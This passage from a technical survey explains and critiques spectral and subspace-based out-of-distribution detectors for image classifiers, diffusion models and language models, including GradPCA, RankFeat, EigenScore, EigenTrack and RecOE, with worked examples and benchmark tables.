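The kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how much training on $x$ affects the output for $x'$. If a small training step on $x$ changes the parameters by $\eta \nabla_w f(x)$, then $f(x')$ changes by about $\eta\, k(x, x')$. When the kernel value is zero, the step leaves $f(x')$ almost unchanged.

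*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou et al., 2025) uses this kernel to detect OOD inputs. With $P$ parameters and $N$ training images, ordinary PCA on gradients would need a $P \times P$ covariance matrix or an $N \times N$ kernel matrix, both far too large. However, the kernel of a well-trained classifier tends to be high for two inputs of the same class and low for two inputs of different classes. If the images are sorted by class, the high values form blocks along the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

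In the ideal case, all images of a class have the same gradient. The $N \times N$ matrix then contains only $C \times C$ different numbers for $C$ classes, each repeated throughout a block, so a $C \times C$ matrix is enough to find the principal directions:

1. Average the gradients of each class, subtract the mean $\bar g$ of these averages, and make the results the columns of a matrix $G$.
2. Compute the eigendecomposition $G^\top G = V \Lambda V^\top$ and keep the $q$ leading eigenvectors, by default enough to hold 99% of the variance.
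3. Convert them into directions in parameter space, $U_q = G V_q \Lambda_q^{-1/2}$.
4. For a new input, compute the share of the centred gradient's length that lies in the span of $U_q$.

With the sign reversed, the anomaly score is

$$S_{\text{GradPCA}}(x) = - \frac{\left\lVert U_q^\top (\nabla_w f(x) - \bar g) \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \nabla_w f(x) - \bar g \right\rVert}.$$

Suppose a network has three parameters and two classes with average gradients (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Subtracting their mean, (1, 1, 0), gives (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), so the only principal direction is (1, −1, 0)/√2. A new input with gradient (2, 0.2, 0.5) becomes (1, −0.8, 0.5) after the same subtraction, and 93% of its length lies along that direction. For an input with gradient (1.2, 1, 1.5), the share is 9%.

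### What the default version measures

A classifier has $C$ outputs, but the method needs a single number $f(x)$. Seleznova and colleagues describe their default choice of $f$ inconsistently, as the largest logit in one place and as the average or sum of the logits in others. They also compute gradients for only some of the parameters, by default those of the classifier layer, $\ell = Wz + b$. The gradient with respect to these parameters contains very little information beyond what is already in the feature vector $z$.

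The derivative of the average logit with respect to each row of $W$ is $z/C$, so the gradient is $C$ scaled copies of the feature vector. The score therefore equals that of PCA on the class means of the ordinary features. If $f$ is the largest logit, the gradient has $z$ in the row of the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. Images with different predicted classes then have perpendicular gradients (ignoring the bias), so the block structure follows from the choice of $f$. With many classes, the score is roughly the cosine of the angle between $z$ and the mean feature vector of the predicted class.

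This also affects how much storage the method needs. Seleznova and colleagues put the worst-case storage for the principal directions of a ResNet with 1,000 ImageNet classes at 7.5 GB. If $f$ is the average logit, storing the same directions as 2,048-dimensional feature vectors would take about 8 MB.

A variant that uses the parameters of an entire block of layers is a better test of whether gradients add information. With a pretrained network on CIFAR-10, it cut the average FPR95 from 20.2% to 10.4%. Another variant, which computes the kernel from a batch of individual images instead of class means, reached 3.0%, compared with 4.9% for nearest neighbours. Both variants need more computing resources, and Seleznova and colleagues recommend them for datasets with few classes.

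### A guarantee and its conditions

GradPCA is one of the few detectors with a proven sufficient condition for an input to be OOD. The condition applies to any feature map $h$, such as the gradient, and uses its uncentred covariance matrix $S = \mathbb{E}[h(X) h(X)^\top]$ over ID inputs. If $h$ is continuous at $x$ and $h(x)$ lies outside the range of $S$, then $x$ is outside the support of the training distribution.

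To see why, let $v$ be the part of $h(x)$ outside the range of $S$. The average of $(v^\top h(X))^2$ over ID inputs is $v^\top S v = 0$, so $h(X)$ has no component along $v$ with probability one. But $h(x)$ does have one, and because $h$ is continuous, so does $h$ at every input close enough to $x$. The ID distribution therefore puts no probability near $x$.

In practice, only an estimate $\hat S$ of the matrix is available. A second theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank $C$ and that the error $\lVert S - \hat S \rVert$ is at most $\epsilon$. If $\lambda_C$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $S$ and $\hat U_C$ holds the top $C$ eigenvectors of $\hat S$, an input is certainly OOD if

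$$\frac{\lVert \hat U_C^\top h(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert h(x) \rVert^2} < 1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C - \epsilon}.$$

With $\lambda_C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.78. Once $\epsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, the limit is zero and no input can qualify.

An input that fails the test may still be OOD. The rank condition is also strict. If ID gradients vary even slightly in every direction, $S$ has full rank and the exact theorem applies to no input. The experiments measure FPR95 and AUROC, which don't show how many inputs the theorem would cover.

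### GradOrth

According to Seleznova and colleagues, *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) computes the gradient of the loss with a uniform distribution as the label, then projects it onto the singular vectors of last-layer activations on ID data. A short projection marks the input as OOD.

Seleznova and colleagues object that nothing justifies using directions from activations in gradient space. For the last layer, though, the connection is direct. If $p$ is the softmax output and $u$ is the uniform distribution, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $(p - u) z^\top$. Its rows are all multiples of $z$, so projecting them onto a subspace of activations makes sense. With $U_q$ now holding the activation directions, the score splits into two factors:

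$$S_{\text{GradOrth}}(x) = - \lVert p - u \rVert \; \lVert U_q^\top z \rVert.$$

The first factor measures confidence, and the second is the length of the feature vector's projection onto the principal subspace. GradOrth therefore resembles the products of residual and logit scores described earlier, and like them it can fail if either factor is misleading.

Behpour's team reports an average FPR95 up to 8% lower than that of the best earlier methods. Seleznova and colleagues found no official code, so they wrote their own version. The table gives their averages for several networks, some pretrained on a larger dataset and some trained from scratch. Each cell shows FPR95 and then AUROC, in percent.

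| Detector | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-10, scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet-1K, pretrained | ImageNet-1K, scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max. softmax | 34.17 / 86.18 | 47.23 / 90.58 | 68.98 / 82.13 | 88.13 / 61.74 | 75.71 / 71.51 |
| Energy | 49.44 / 77.96 | 30.95 / 90.88 | 58.41 / 85.51 | 77.80 / 67.60 | 56.64 / 83.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.85 / 98.95 | 35.86 / 94.06 | 32.77 / 92.19 | 67.15 / 72.97 | 75.86 / 61.31 |
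| Mahalanobis | 8.40 / 98.43 | 55.08 / 90.43 | 42.71 / 90.71 | 61.97 / 74.72 | 81.14 / 43.59 |
| GradOrth | 73.95 / 79.74 | 40.42 / 91.97 | 31.79 / 92.89 | 95.88 / 66.08 | 34.97 / 90.34 |
| GradPCA | 20.15 / 95.96 | 36.82 / 92.85 | 27.87 / 94.01 | 66.22 / 82.10 | 36.62 / 90.22 |

GradPCA beats the maximum softmax probability in every column and never fails as badly as GradOrth or the Mahalanobis distance sometimes do, but it is rarely the best detector. Nearest neighbours did better on both CIFAR-10 networks, even though Seleznova and colleagues gave that detector only 10,000 training images. For ImageNet-1K, that is about ten images per class, so the nearest-neighbour results there probably understate how well the method can perform.

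GradPCA processed more than 2,000 images per second on small datasets. On ImageNet-1K it processed 103 to 128, compared with over 450 for the maximum softmax probability. Computing the class means took about 90 minutes.

### RankFeat: removing the largest component of an activation map

The detectors described so far compare a new input with directions fitted to the training data. Song, Sebe and Wang (2022), in *RankFeat*, instead analyse the spectrum of each input separately. Before an image network condenses its activations into one feature vector, it has an activation map, with a value for each channel at each position in the image. Arranged with channels as rows and positions as columns, the map is a matrix $M$ with singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$

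Song and colleagues observed that $s_1$ tends to be larger for OOD inputs and that the corresponding component largely determines which class the network assigns to them. RankFeat removes that component:

$$M' = M - s_1 u_1 v_1^\top,$$

where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the singular vectors that belong to $s_1$. The remaining layers then compute logits from $M'$, and the detector takes their energy score. The singular value itself is not the score.

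A made-up example with two channels and two positions shows why this can help. Take an OOD map and an ID map,

$$M_{\text{OOD}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{ID}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 8 and 2 for the OOD map, and 5 and 4 for the ID map. Removing the largest component leaves

$$M'_{\text{OOD}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M'_{\text{ID}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

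If the next layer averages over positions, the OOD features fall from (4, 4) to (0, 0), leaving no evidence for a confident classification. The ID features fall from (2.5, 2) to (0, 2), so the evidence from the second channel remains.

RankFeat needs no training data except to set the threshold, but it has to find the leading singular component of every new activation map. An extended paper, *RankFeat&RankWeight* (Song, Wang and Sebe, 2023), also removes a rank-1 component from the network's weights. This has to be done only once, because the weights are the same for all inputs.

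The original RankFeat paper reports an average FPR95 17.90% lower than that of the best earlier method. RankFeat does much worse on CIFAR-100, where *RankOOD* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 80.6% on near-OOD sets and 69.5% on far-OOD sets, compared with 54.8% and 58.7% for the maximum softmax probability. The largest component probably also contains much of the evidence for the correct class in ID images, and removing it helps only if the other components contain enough evidence on their own.

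### EigenScore: uncertainty in a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, a denoiser $D$ receives a noisy image $x_t = x + \sigma_t n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength, and learns to recover $x$. The best possible output is the average of all clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability given $x_t$.

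These models can also estimate the likelihood of an image, but Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, found that using low likelihood to detect OOD inputs worked only slightly better than chance. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 55.8% for CIFAR-100 and 54.5% for SVHN. They attribute this to the model's emphasis on low-level image statistics over what an image shows. Scores based on the gradient of the log-density were also unreliable, and on SVHN they were lower for OOD images than for ID images.

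EigenScore measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image. For an ideal denoiser, the covariance of the possible clean images is

$$\operatorname{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2 \, \nabla D(x_t),$$

where $\nabla D$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. If a small change in the noisy image changes the output a lot along some direction, the clean image is uncertain in that direction. The leading eigenvalues of the covariance measure the largest such uncertainties.

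The full Jacobian would be too large to compute for every image. EigenScore starts with random directions $v$ and repeatedly replaces each one with

$$\frac{D(x_t + c v) - D(x_t - c v)}{2c}$$

for a small $c$, making the directions perpendicular and rescaling them after each round. They converge to the leading eigenvectors, and the amount by which the last round stretches them, times $\sigma_t^2$, gives the eigenvalues. The detector adds up the top three eigenvalues, standardises the sum at each noise level using the training images, and adds the results across levels. With 20 noise samples at each of five levels, every round takes 600 runs of the denoiser per image, which makes EigenScore far more expensive than detectors that need one pass through a classifier.

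#### Does uncertainty always grow on OOD inputs?

Shoushtari and colleagues argue that it does so systematically, but their proof shows only that, on OOD images, a denoiser trained on ID data does worse on average than one trained on those OOD images. Detection requires comparing a single denoiser's behaviour on ID and OOD images, and some OOD images may be easier to denoise than ID images. In addition, the expected error equals the average posterior variance only for images from the distribution the denoiser has learned.

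A denoiser's uncertainty can practically vanish even far from the data. Suppose the clean data are one-dimensional, taking the values −1 and +1 with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The ideal denoiser is then $D(x_t) = \tanh(4 x_t)$, and the posterior variance is $1 - \tanh^2(4 x_t)$. The variance is 0.001 at $x_t = 1$ and 1 at $x_t = 0$, halfway between the two values. At $x_t = 3$, far outside the data, it is practically zero because +1 is by far the more likely clean value. A trained denoiser may behave differently there, so whether its uncertainty grows has to be tested.

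The paper also gives an incorrect explanation for why heavy noise makes detection harder. It claims in a lemma that all eigenvalues approach $\sigma_t^2$ as the noise grows. The posterior covariance instead approaches the covariance of the training data, because a very noisy image carries almost no information about the original. For Gaussian data with variance 4 and noise with variance 100, the posterior variance is $400/104 \approx 3.85$, far below 100. The practical conclusion still holds, because all inputs end up with nearly the same eigenvalues.

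#### Results and tuning

The table gives AUROC in percent for several pairs of datasets. DDPM-OOD, another diffusion-based detector, scores an image by how well the model reconstructs it from a noisy version. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| ID set | OOD set | Likelihood | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore, tuned | EigenScore, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 55.8 | 61.8 | 88.4 | 86.9 |
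| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 54.5 | 94.4 | 82.5 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 48.0 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 48.1 | 87.0 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 48.4 | 49.6 | 70.0 | 44.8 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 63.5 | 96.3 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 58.4 | 81.7 | 86.9 | 83.4 |

Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels separately for each pair, using 500 images from the OOD dataset, so the last column, with fixed settings, is more realistic. There, the average lead over DDPM-OOD shrinks from 5.2 points to 1.7, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CelebA falls below chance. Uncertainty at those noise levels was lower on faces than on ID images, so it isn't always higher on OOD inputs.

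The result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is much more convincing. Even without tuning, EigenScore is about 25 points ahead of DDPM-OOD on these two datasets, which have very similar image statistics. The spectrum also matters, since the largest eigenvalue alone had an average AUROC of 84.0%, compared with only 65.2% for a score based on the total denoising error.

### EigenTrack: hidden states of a language model

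For each token, which is a word or piece of a word, every layer of a language model produces a vector of activations called a hidden state. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tracks the spectrum of these vectors as the model generates text. It joins the hidden states from several layers into one long vector per token and stacks the vectors of the most recent $N$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $H$. The spectrum consists of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i = s_i^2 / N$, where $s_i$ are the singular values of $H$.

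To judge how much structure these eigenvalues show, EigenTrack compares them with those of pure noise. Suppose the entries of an $N \times D$ matrix are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The true variance is the same in every direction, but the eigenvalues computed from a sample still spread out. For large matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution, and the non-zero ones fall between

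$$\sigma^2 \left( 1 - \sqrt{D/N} \right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2 \left( 1 + \sqrt{D/N} \right)^2.$$

With 400 samples of 100 features and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the range for noise eigenvalues is 0.25 to 2.25, so an eigenvalue of 5 would suggest a real pattern but one of 2 would not. A language model has far more features than the window has tokens. With 50 tokens and 4,096 features, at most 50 eigenvalues are non-zero, and for pure noise they would fall between about 65 and 101.

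EigenTrack is based on the hypothesis that hidden states lose structure and move closer to the noise law when the model hallucinates or receives OOD input. In a plot for a LLaMa model with three billion parameters, hidden states were closer to the law for hallucinated text than for factual text. The law's assumptions fit poorly, though, because the hidden states of neighbouring tokens and layers are strongly related even in ordinary text. The law therefore works better as a fixed reference point than as a model of normal behaviour.

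At each step, EigenTrack condenses the spectrum into 22 numbers, including the leading eigenvalues, the ratios between them, their entropy and two measures of distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network takes these numbers in sequence and classifies the text as normal or anomalous. Ettori and colleagues train the network on labelled examples of both, which makes EigenTrack the only detector in this section that learns a classifier from OOD examples. Computing the singular values takes time proportional to $N^2 D$ for each window. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance between speed and accuracy.

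For OOD detection, Ettori and colleagues used general questions from WebQuestions as ID inputs and legal questions from Eurlex as OOD inputs. They state that the models had not seen the Eurlex questions during pretraining. The table gives AUROC in percent for three LLaMa models, with sizes in billions of parameters. ODIN is a softmax score computed at a high temperature after a small change to the input.

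| Detector | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 85.5 | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| Cosine distance | 81.9 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| ODIN | 80.1 | 84.2 | 92.1 |
| Energy | 83.2 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
| Max. softmax | 70.1 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

On the largest model, EigenTrack leads ODIN by only 0.3 points, even though ODIN used no labelled OOD examples. Since EigenTrack's classifier was trained on questions from the same two datasets as the test, it may have learned to recognise legal language. The experiment doesn't show whether it would detect other kinds of unfamiliar input. Ettori's master's thesis, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), presents EigenTrack at greater length and uses the same random-matrix theory to compress networks by keeping the directions whose eigenvalues stand out from the noise.

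Ettori and colleagues also test EigenTrack on detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported outputs. This is a different problem from detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because a model can hallucinate in reply to an ordinary question and can answer an unusual one correctly. On the 7B model, EigenTrack detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 89.4%, compared with 87.1% for LapEigvals, a detector that uses the spectra of attention maps.

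The test blurs the difference between detecting a mismatched input and detecting a false answer. The model received a passage with either its own question or an unrelated one. Answers to the unrelated questions were labelled as hallucinations, and a second language model checked the answers. A classifier could therefore do well by noticing that the question doesn't match the passage, without detecting whether the answer is true.

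## Training the network and its subspaces together

EigenTrack trains a classifier on OOD examples but leaves the language model unchanged. Other methods use OOD examples to change the network. A post-hoc detector can't change the network's features, and some OOD inputs may have features that fit the principal subspace well. Fine-tuning can move those features away from the subspace.

### Outlier exposure

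The standard way to do this is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced. The method uses a stand-in set of other images, the outliers, in place of the unknown OOD inputs. It fine-tunes the network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} \log p_c(x')\Bigr].$$

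The first term is the usual classification loss, with $y$ the correct class. The second is lowest when every class gets probability $1/C$, so the network learns to make low-confidence predictions on outliers. The detector can then use the maximum softmax probability as before.

For CIFAR-10 classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from a large collection of small web images and tested on other datasets. The average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100.

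This loss acts on the classifier's output. PFS, a method from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adds one that acts on the features. Under neural collapse, the ID features of each class line up with that class's weight vector $w_c$ in the last layer. PFS therefore pushes outlier features out of the space that the weight vectors span, by minimising the average absolute cosine

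$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_c \frac{|z^\top w_c|}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert w_c \rVert}.$$

The outlier exposure and PFS losses are similar. In a fully collapsed classifier with equal biases, the weight vectors add up to zero, so equal logits force $z$ to be perpendicular to all of them. But outlier exposure can also flatten the softmax by making $z$ very short, while the PFS loss depends only on the direction of $z$. PFS also needs more features than classes. With 768 features and 1,000 classes, the weight vectors normally span the whole space, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them.

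### RecOE: one subspace for ID features and one for outliers

PFS takes its subspace from the classifier's weights. RecOE, from Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead learns two subspaces while it fine-tunes the network. It scales each feature vector to unit length, $\bar z = z / \lVert z \rVert$, and computes two squared reconstruction errors:

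$$E_{\text{in}}(x) = \left\lVert (I - U_{\text{in}} U_{\text{in}}^\top)(\bar z - \mu_{\text{in}}) \right\rVert^2, \qquad E_{\text{aux}}(x) = \left\lVert (I - U_{\text{aux}} U_{\text{aux}}^\top)(\bar z - \mu_{\text{aux}}) \right\rVert^2.$$

The columns of $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{aux}}$ are the $k$ directions of the ID and the outlier subspace, and the two centres are running averages from training. The anomaly score is the difference between the errors:

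$$S_{\text{RecOE}}(x) = E_{\text{in}}(x) - E_{\text{aux}}(x).$$

Suppose there are three features, both centres are at the origin, and the subspaces are the first and second axes. The vector (0.8, 0, 0.6) has errors of 0.36 and 1, so its score is −0.64. The vector (0, 0.8, 0.6) has a score of 0.64. The vector (0, 0, 1) fits neither subspace, but its score is 0, midway between the other two, even though its ordinary reconstruction error is as high as possible.

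Fine-tuning minimises the classification loss plus a weighted sum of three others:

$$L_{\text{fit}} = \sum_{\text{ID}} E_{\text{in}} + \sum_{\text{outliers}} E_{\text{aux}},$$

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \sum_{\text{ID}} \max(0,\, m - E_{\text{aux}}) + \sum_{\text{outliers}} \max(0,\, m - E_{\text{in}}),$$

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \left\lVert U_{\text{in}}^\top U_{\text{aux}} \right\rVert_F^2.$$

The fitting loss pulls each kind of data towards its own subspace. The separation loss pushes the data away from the other subspace until its error there reaches a margin $m$. The orthogonality loss is the sum of the squared inner products between the directions of the two subspaces, so it is zero when the subspaces are perpendicular.

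On CIFAR-10 the margin is 0.5, but on ImageNet-1K it is 5, which no error can reach. The scaled feature vector has length one and the centre has length at most one, so an error is never above 4. The separation loss therefore never switches off, and up to a constant

$$L_{\text{fit}} + L_{\text{sep}} = \sum_{\text{ID}} S_{\text{RecOE}} - \sum_{\text{outliers}} S_{\text{RecOE}}.$$

On ImageNet, then, RecOE simply trains the network to give ID images low anomaly scores and outliers high ones.

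The error formula is correct only if each matrix has perpendicular columns of length one. An ordinary gradient step would break this condition, so RecOE updates the two matrices with Riemannian Adam, an optimiser that keeps them in the set of matrices that satisfy the condition (the Stiefel manifold).

RecOE also increases the number of directions in stages. It starts with half of the final number and repeatedly adds half of the remainder, so for $k = 64$ the sequence is 32, 48, 56, 60, 62, 63, 64. The new directions are random but perpendicular to the existing ones. Shen and colleagues want the first directions to capture the strongest variation before poorly estimated ones can interfere.

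### Results and ablations

The table compares RecOE with other methods that fine-tune on outliers. DivOE perturbs the outliers to make them more varied, and VPC arranges the features around predefined geometric references. The outliers came from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet-21K for ImageNet-1K. Each cell gives average FPR95 and AUROC, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
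|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 13.76 / 97.53 | 61.94 / 81.58 |
| DivOE | 11.66 / 97.82 | 60.12 / 81.96 |
| PFS | 8.95 / 95.43 | 60.19 / 83.27 |
| VPC | 15.12 / 96.51 | 56.50 / 84.70 |
| RecOE | 4.36 / 98.68 | 36.32 / 91.06 |

RecOE has the best averages on both datasets, and its classification accuracy is within a quarter of a percentage point of outlier exposure's. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from Places365, where FPR95 falls from 44.86% to 8.27%. Outlier exposure already had an FPR95 of zero on two of the five test sets, including LSUN-Resize, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from their benchmark because artefacts in its images make detection trivial.

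In CIFAR-10 tests that removed one loss at a time, FPR95 rose most without the separation loss, reaching 29.19%, which is worse than ordinary outlier exposure. FPR95 was 14.89% without the fitting loss and 4.77% without the orthogonality loss. The last figure differs from the full method's by less than the standard deviation of 0.76 points across three runs.

Shen and colleagues also varied which subspaces they used on ImageNet-1K.

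| Subspaces in training | Subspaces in scoring | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID only | ID only | 38.18 | 90.58 |
| Outliers only | Outliers only | 76.61 | 70.06 |
| Both | ID only | 44.24 | 88.70 |
| Both | Outliers only | 39.05 | 88.74 |
| Both | Both | 36.32 | 91.06 |

The paper calls the two-subspace design indispensable, which is too strong. Training with the ID subspace alone raises FPR95 by 1.86 points, less than the full method's standard deviation of 2.04 points on ImageNet. The same goes for raising the number of directions in stages. With all directions present from the start, FPR95 was 38.46%.

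A faster version freezes the network and learns only the two subspaces, taking about a tenth of the time per epoch. Its FPR95 was 46.78%, compared with 58.40% for CoP, which applies PCA to the same scaled features without outliers. Learning from outliers therefore seems to lower FPR95 by about 12 points even with fixed features, though the two methods also keep different numbers of directions. The frozen version doesn't add directions in stages, so the right comparison for the effect of fine-tuning is the fine-tuned version without stages, which had an FPR95 of 38.46%, another 8 points lower.

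Freezing leaves the classifier unchanged, so the frozen version's lower classification accuracy, 68.72%, must be that of the starting network. Shen and colleagues instead describe it as a drawback of freezing. The figure is oddly low, since Zhang and colleagues measured 76.18% for the standard pretrained ResNet-50.

### How much depends on the outliers

RecOE's results on ImageNet-1K vary widely between test sets. Its FPR95 was 7.85% on iNaturalist, 30.67% on SUN, 51.69% on Places and 55.08% on Textures. On Textures, Mahalanobis++ reached 5.71% without fine-tuning. Overlap with ImageNet's classes can account for less than half of the Textures images that RecOE accepts.

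The outliers probably explain much of this pattern. The iNaturalist test images all show plants, and ImageNet-21K has many plant classes, but most of its images are pictures of things rather than close-ups of patterns. PFS and VPC, which also train on outliers, had FPR95s of 60% and 56% on Textures.

If outliers and test images share classes, a good result may reflect ordinary supervised learning. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in the first version of their benchmark. They now provide no outlier set for ImageNet-1K, because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test sets. One of those test sets, SSB-hard, comes from ImageNet-21K. Shen and colleagues don't describe removing shared classes.

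Shen and colleagues ran one test with less varied outliers, using 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. FPR95 improved from 69.17% with outlier exposure to 63.57% with RecOE, but AUROC fell from 85.78% to 80.78%. RecOE rejects slightly more OOD images at the usual threshold, but separates the ones it misses from ID images much less well. These figures imply that a missed OOD image scores higher than roughly 71% of ID images with RecOE and 81% with outlier exposure. They conclude that RecOE doesn't depend solely on a diverse outlier set. That may be true, but its lead in FPR95 shrank from 26 points to 6 and its lead in AUROC disappeared.

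Ordinary outlier exposure has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes, using the other 800 as outliers. Compared with the maximum softmax probability of a normally trained network, this raised AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8% on near-OOD sets but lowered it from 90.1% to 89.0% on far-OOD sets.

Outliers don't have to resemble the OOD inputs the network will later face. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using natural photographs as outliers helped a house-number classifier detect emojis. But variety matters. When they used noisy copies of ID images as outliers, the network memorised the noise and failed to detect new kinds of OOD input. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images helped little in detecting subtle defects in manufactured goods.

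### Learning from ID data alone

Fang and colleagues leave the network fixed and learn the kernel from ID labels. To select random cosines $\phi_n$ for two classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, they look for weights $q_n$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} y_i y_j \sum_n q_n\, \phi_n(\bar z_i)\, \phi_n(\bar z_j),$$

while staying close to uniform. The product $y_i y_j$ is 1 for two images of the same class and −1 otherwise.

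Fang and colleagues' best version combines Nyström landmarks with the Gaussian-process kernel. It beat RecOE on the same four test sets and architecture, with an average FPR95 of 32.34%, and needed no outliers or fine-tuning. Even the Nyström version with a hand-set width comes close to RecOE. Shen and colleagues include the random-feature version in their comparison but not the Nyström one, so their tables make training on outliers look more necessary than it is. Fang and colleagues suggest adding outliers to kernel learning as a next step.

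Tonin, Patrinos and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine*, had already trained a network and an orthonormal basis together, using neither outliers nor class labels. An encoder $\phi$ maps each image to a centred feature vector, and a decoder $\psi$ turns the projected vector back into an image. Training minimises the average of

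$$\left\lVert (I - U U^\top)\, \phi(x) \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \left\lVert x - \psi\bigl(U U^\top \phi(x)\bigr) \right\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the kernel PCA error for the kernel $\phi(x)^\top \phi(y)$. Alone, it would be useless as a training goal because the encoder could make it zero by mapping every image to the same point. The second term prevents this because the decoder has to recover the image.

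Either the first term or the whole sum can be the anomaly score. The table gives AUROC in percent. The models were trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothes), except in the last row, where they were trained on normal heartbeats. The variational autoencoder (VAE) is another model that learns to reconstruct its inputs. The dSprites dataset contains simple geometric shapes.

| OOD set | Kernel PCA error | Whole sum | VAE |
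|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7 | 69.4 | 99.4 |
| dSprites | 99.2 | 11.6 | 85.8 |
| SVHN | 95.6 | 99.6 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Abnormal heartbeats | 50.4 | 94.0 | 93.9 |

Tonin and colleagues recommend the kernel PCA error for OOD data close to the training data and the whole sum for data further away. This advice is hard to follow unless you know which OOD inputs to expect, and the wrong choice can fail badly. The whole sum ranks almost all dSprites images as more normal than images of clothes, probably because simple shapes are easy to reconstruct. On heartbeats, the kernel PCA error is no better than guessing.

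### Perturbing the residual

P-OCS, from Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, needs no retraining at all. It starts from ordinary PCA on the features of a trained network and applies a random change to the residual only. If $r = U_p^\top (z - \mu)$ holds the coordinates along the discarded directions, one step replaces $r$ by $Ar$, with

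$$A = \bigl[(1 - \varepsilon) I + \varepsilon Q\bigr] D,$$

where $Q$ is a random orthogonal matrix and $D$ a random diagonal one. The anomaly score is the distance the feature vector moves, $\lVert (A - I)\, r \rVert$.

Huang and colleagues argue that the perturbation exposes differences that other scores miss. But the score depends on the input only through $r$, and $A$ contains no information about the data. If $Q$ is uniformly random and the entries of $D$ are independent draws from one distribution, the average squared score is a constant times $\lVert r \rVert^2$, so P-OCS is the plain reconstruction error with added noise.

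On photographs of skin diseases, they nevertheless report that a single step raised AUROC from 99.77% to 100% and cut FPR95 from 42.04% to 0%. The two starting figures can't both be correct. If 5% of ID inputs score above a threshold and 42% of OOD inputs score below it, at least 2.1% of ID-OOD pairs are in the wrong order, so AUROC can't be above 97.9%. Until someone explains these numbers, they are poor evidence that the perturbation helps.

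## Where spectral detectors fail

### OOD inputs with ordinary features

The reconstruction error is zero for every input whose features lie in the principal subspace, as with input B in the earlier three-feature example. The Mahalanobis distance or a Gaussian kernel can still reject such an input if it lies far from the training data within the subspace. Neither helps if the network gives an OOD input the same features as an ID input, which researchers call feature collapse. (This is not the same as neural collapse.)

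A detector that uses only the feature vector $h(x)$ of an input $x$ computes a score $S(x) = g(h(x))$ for some function $g$. Whatever $g$ is, two inputs with the same features get the same score. This applies to kernel PCA and nearest neighbours, and also to the energy score, which is computed from logits that depend only on the features.

Exact coincidence is rare, but partial overlap also limits detection. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the ID and OOD features, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one region. The features that a detector accepts form such a region, so

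$$\text{FPR95} \ge 0.95 - \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.3$, no score computed from these features can have an FPR95 below 65%. A better kernel or covariance estimate would not change this, because $\delta$ depends only on the network and the data.

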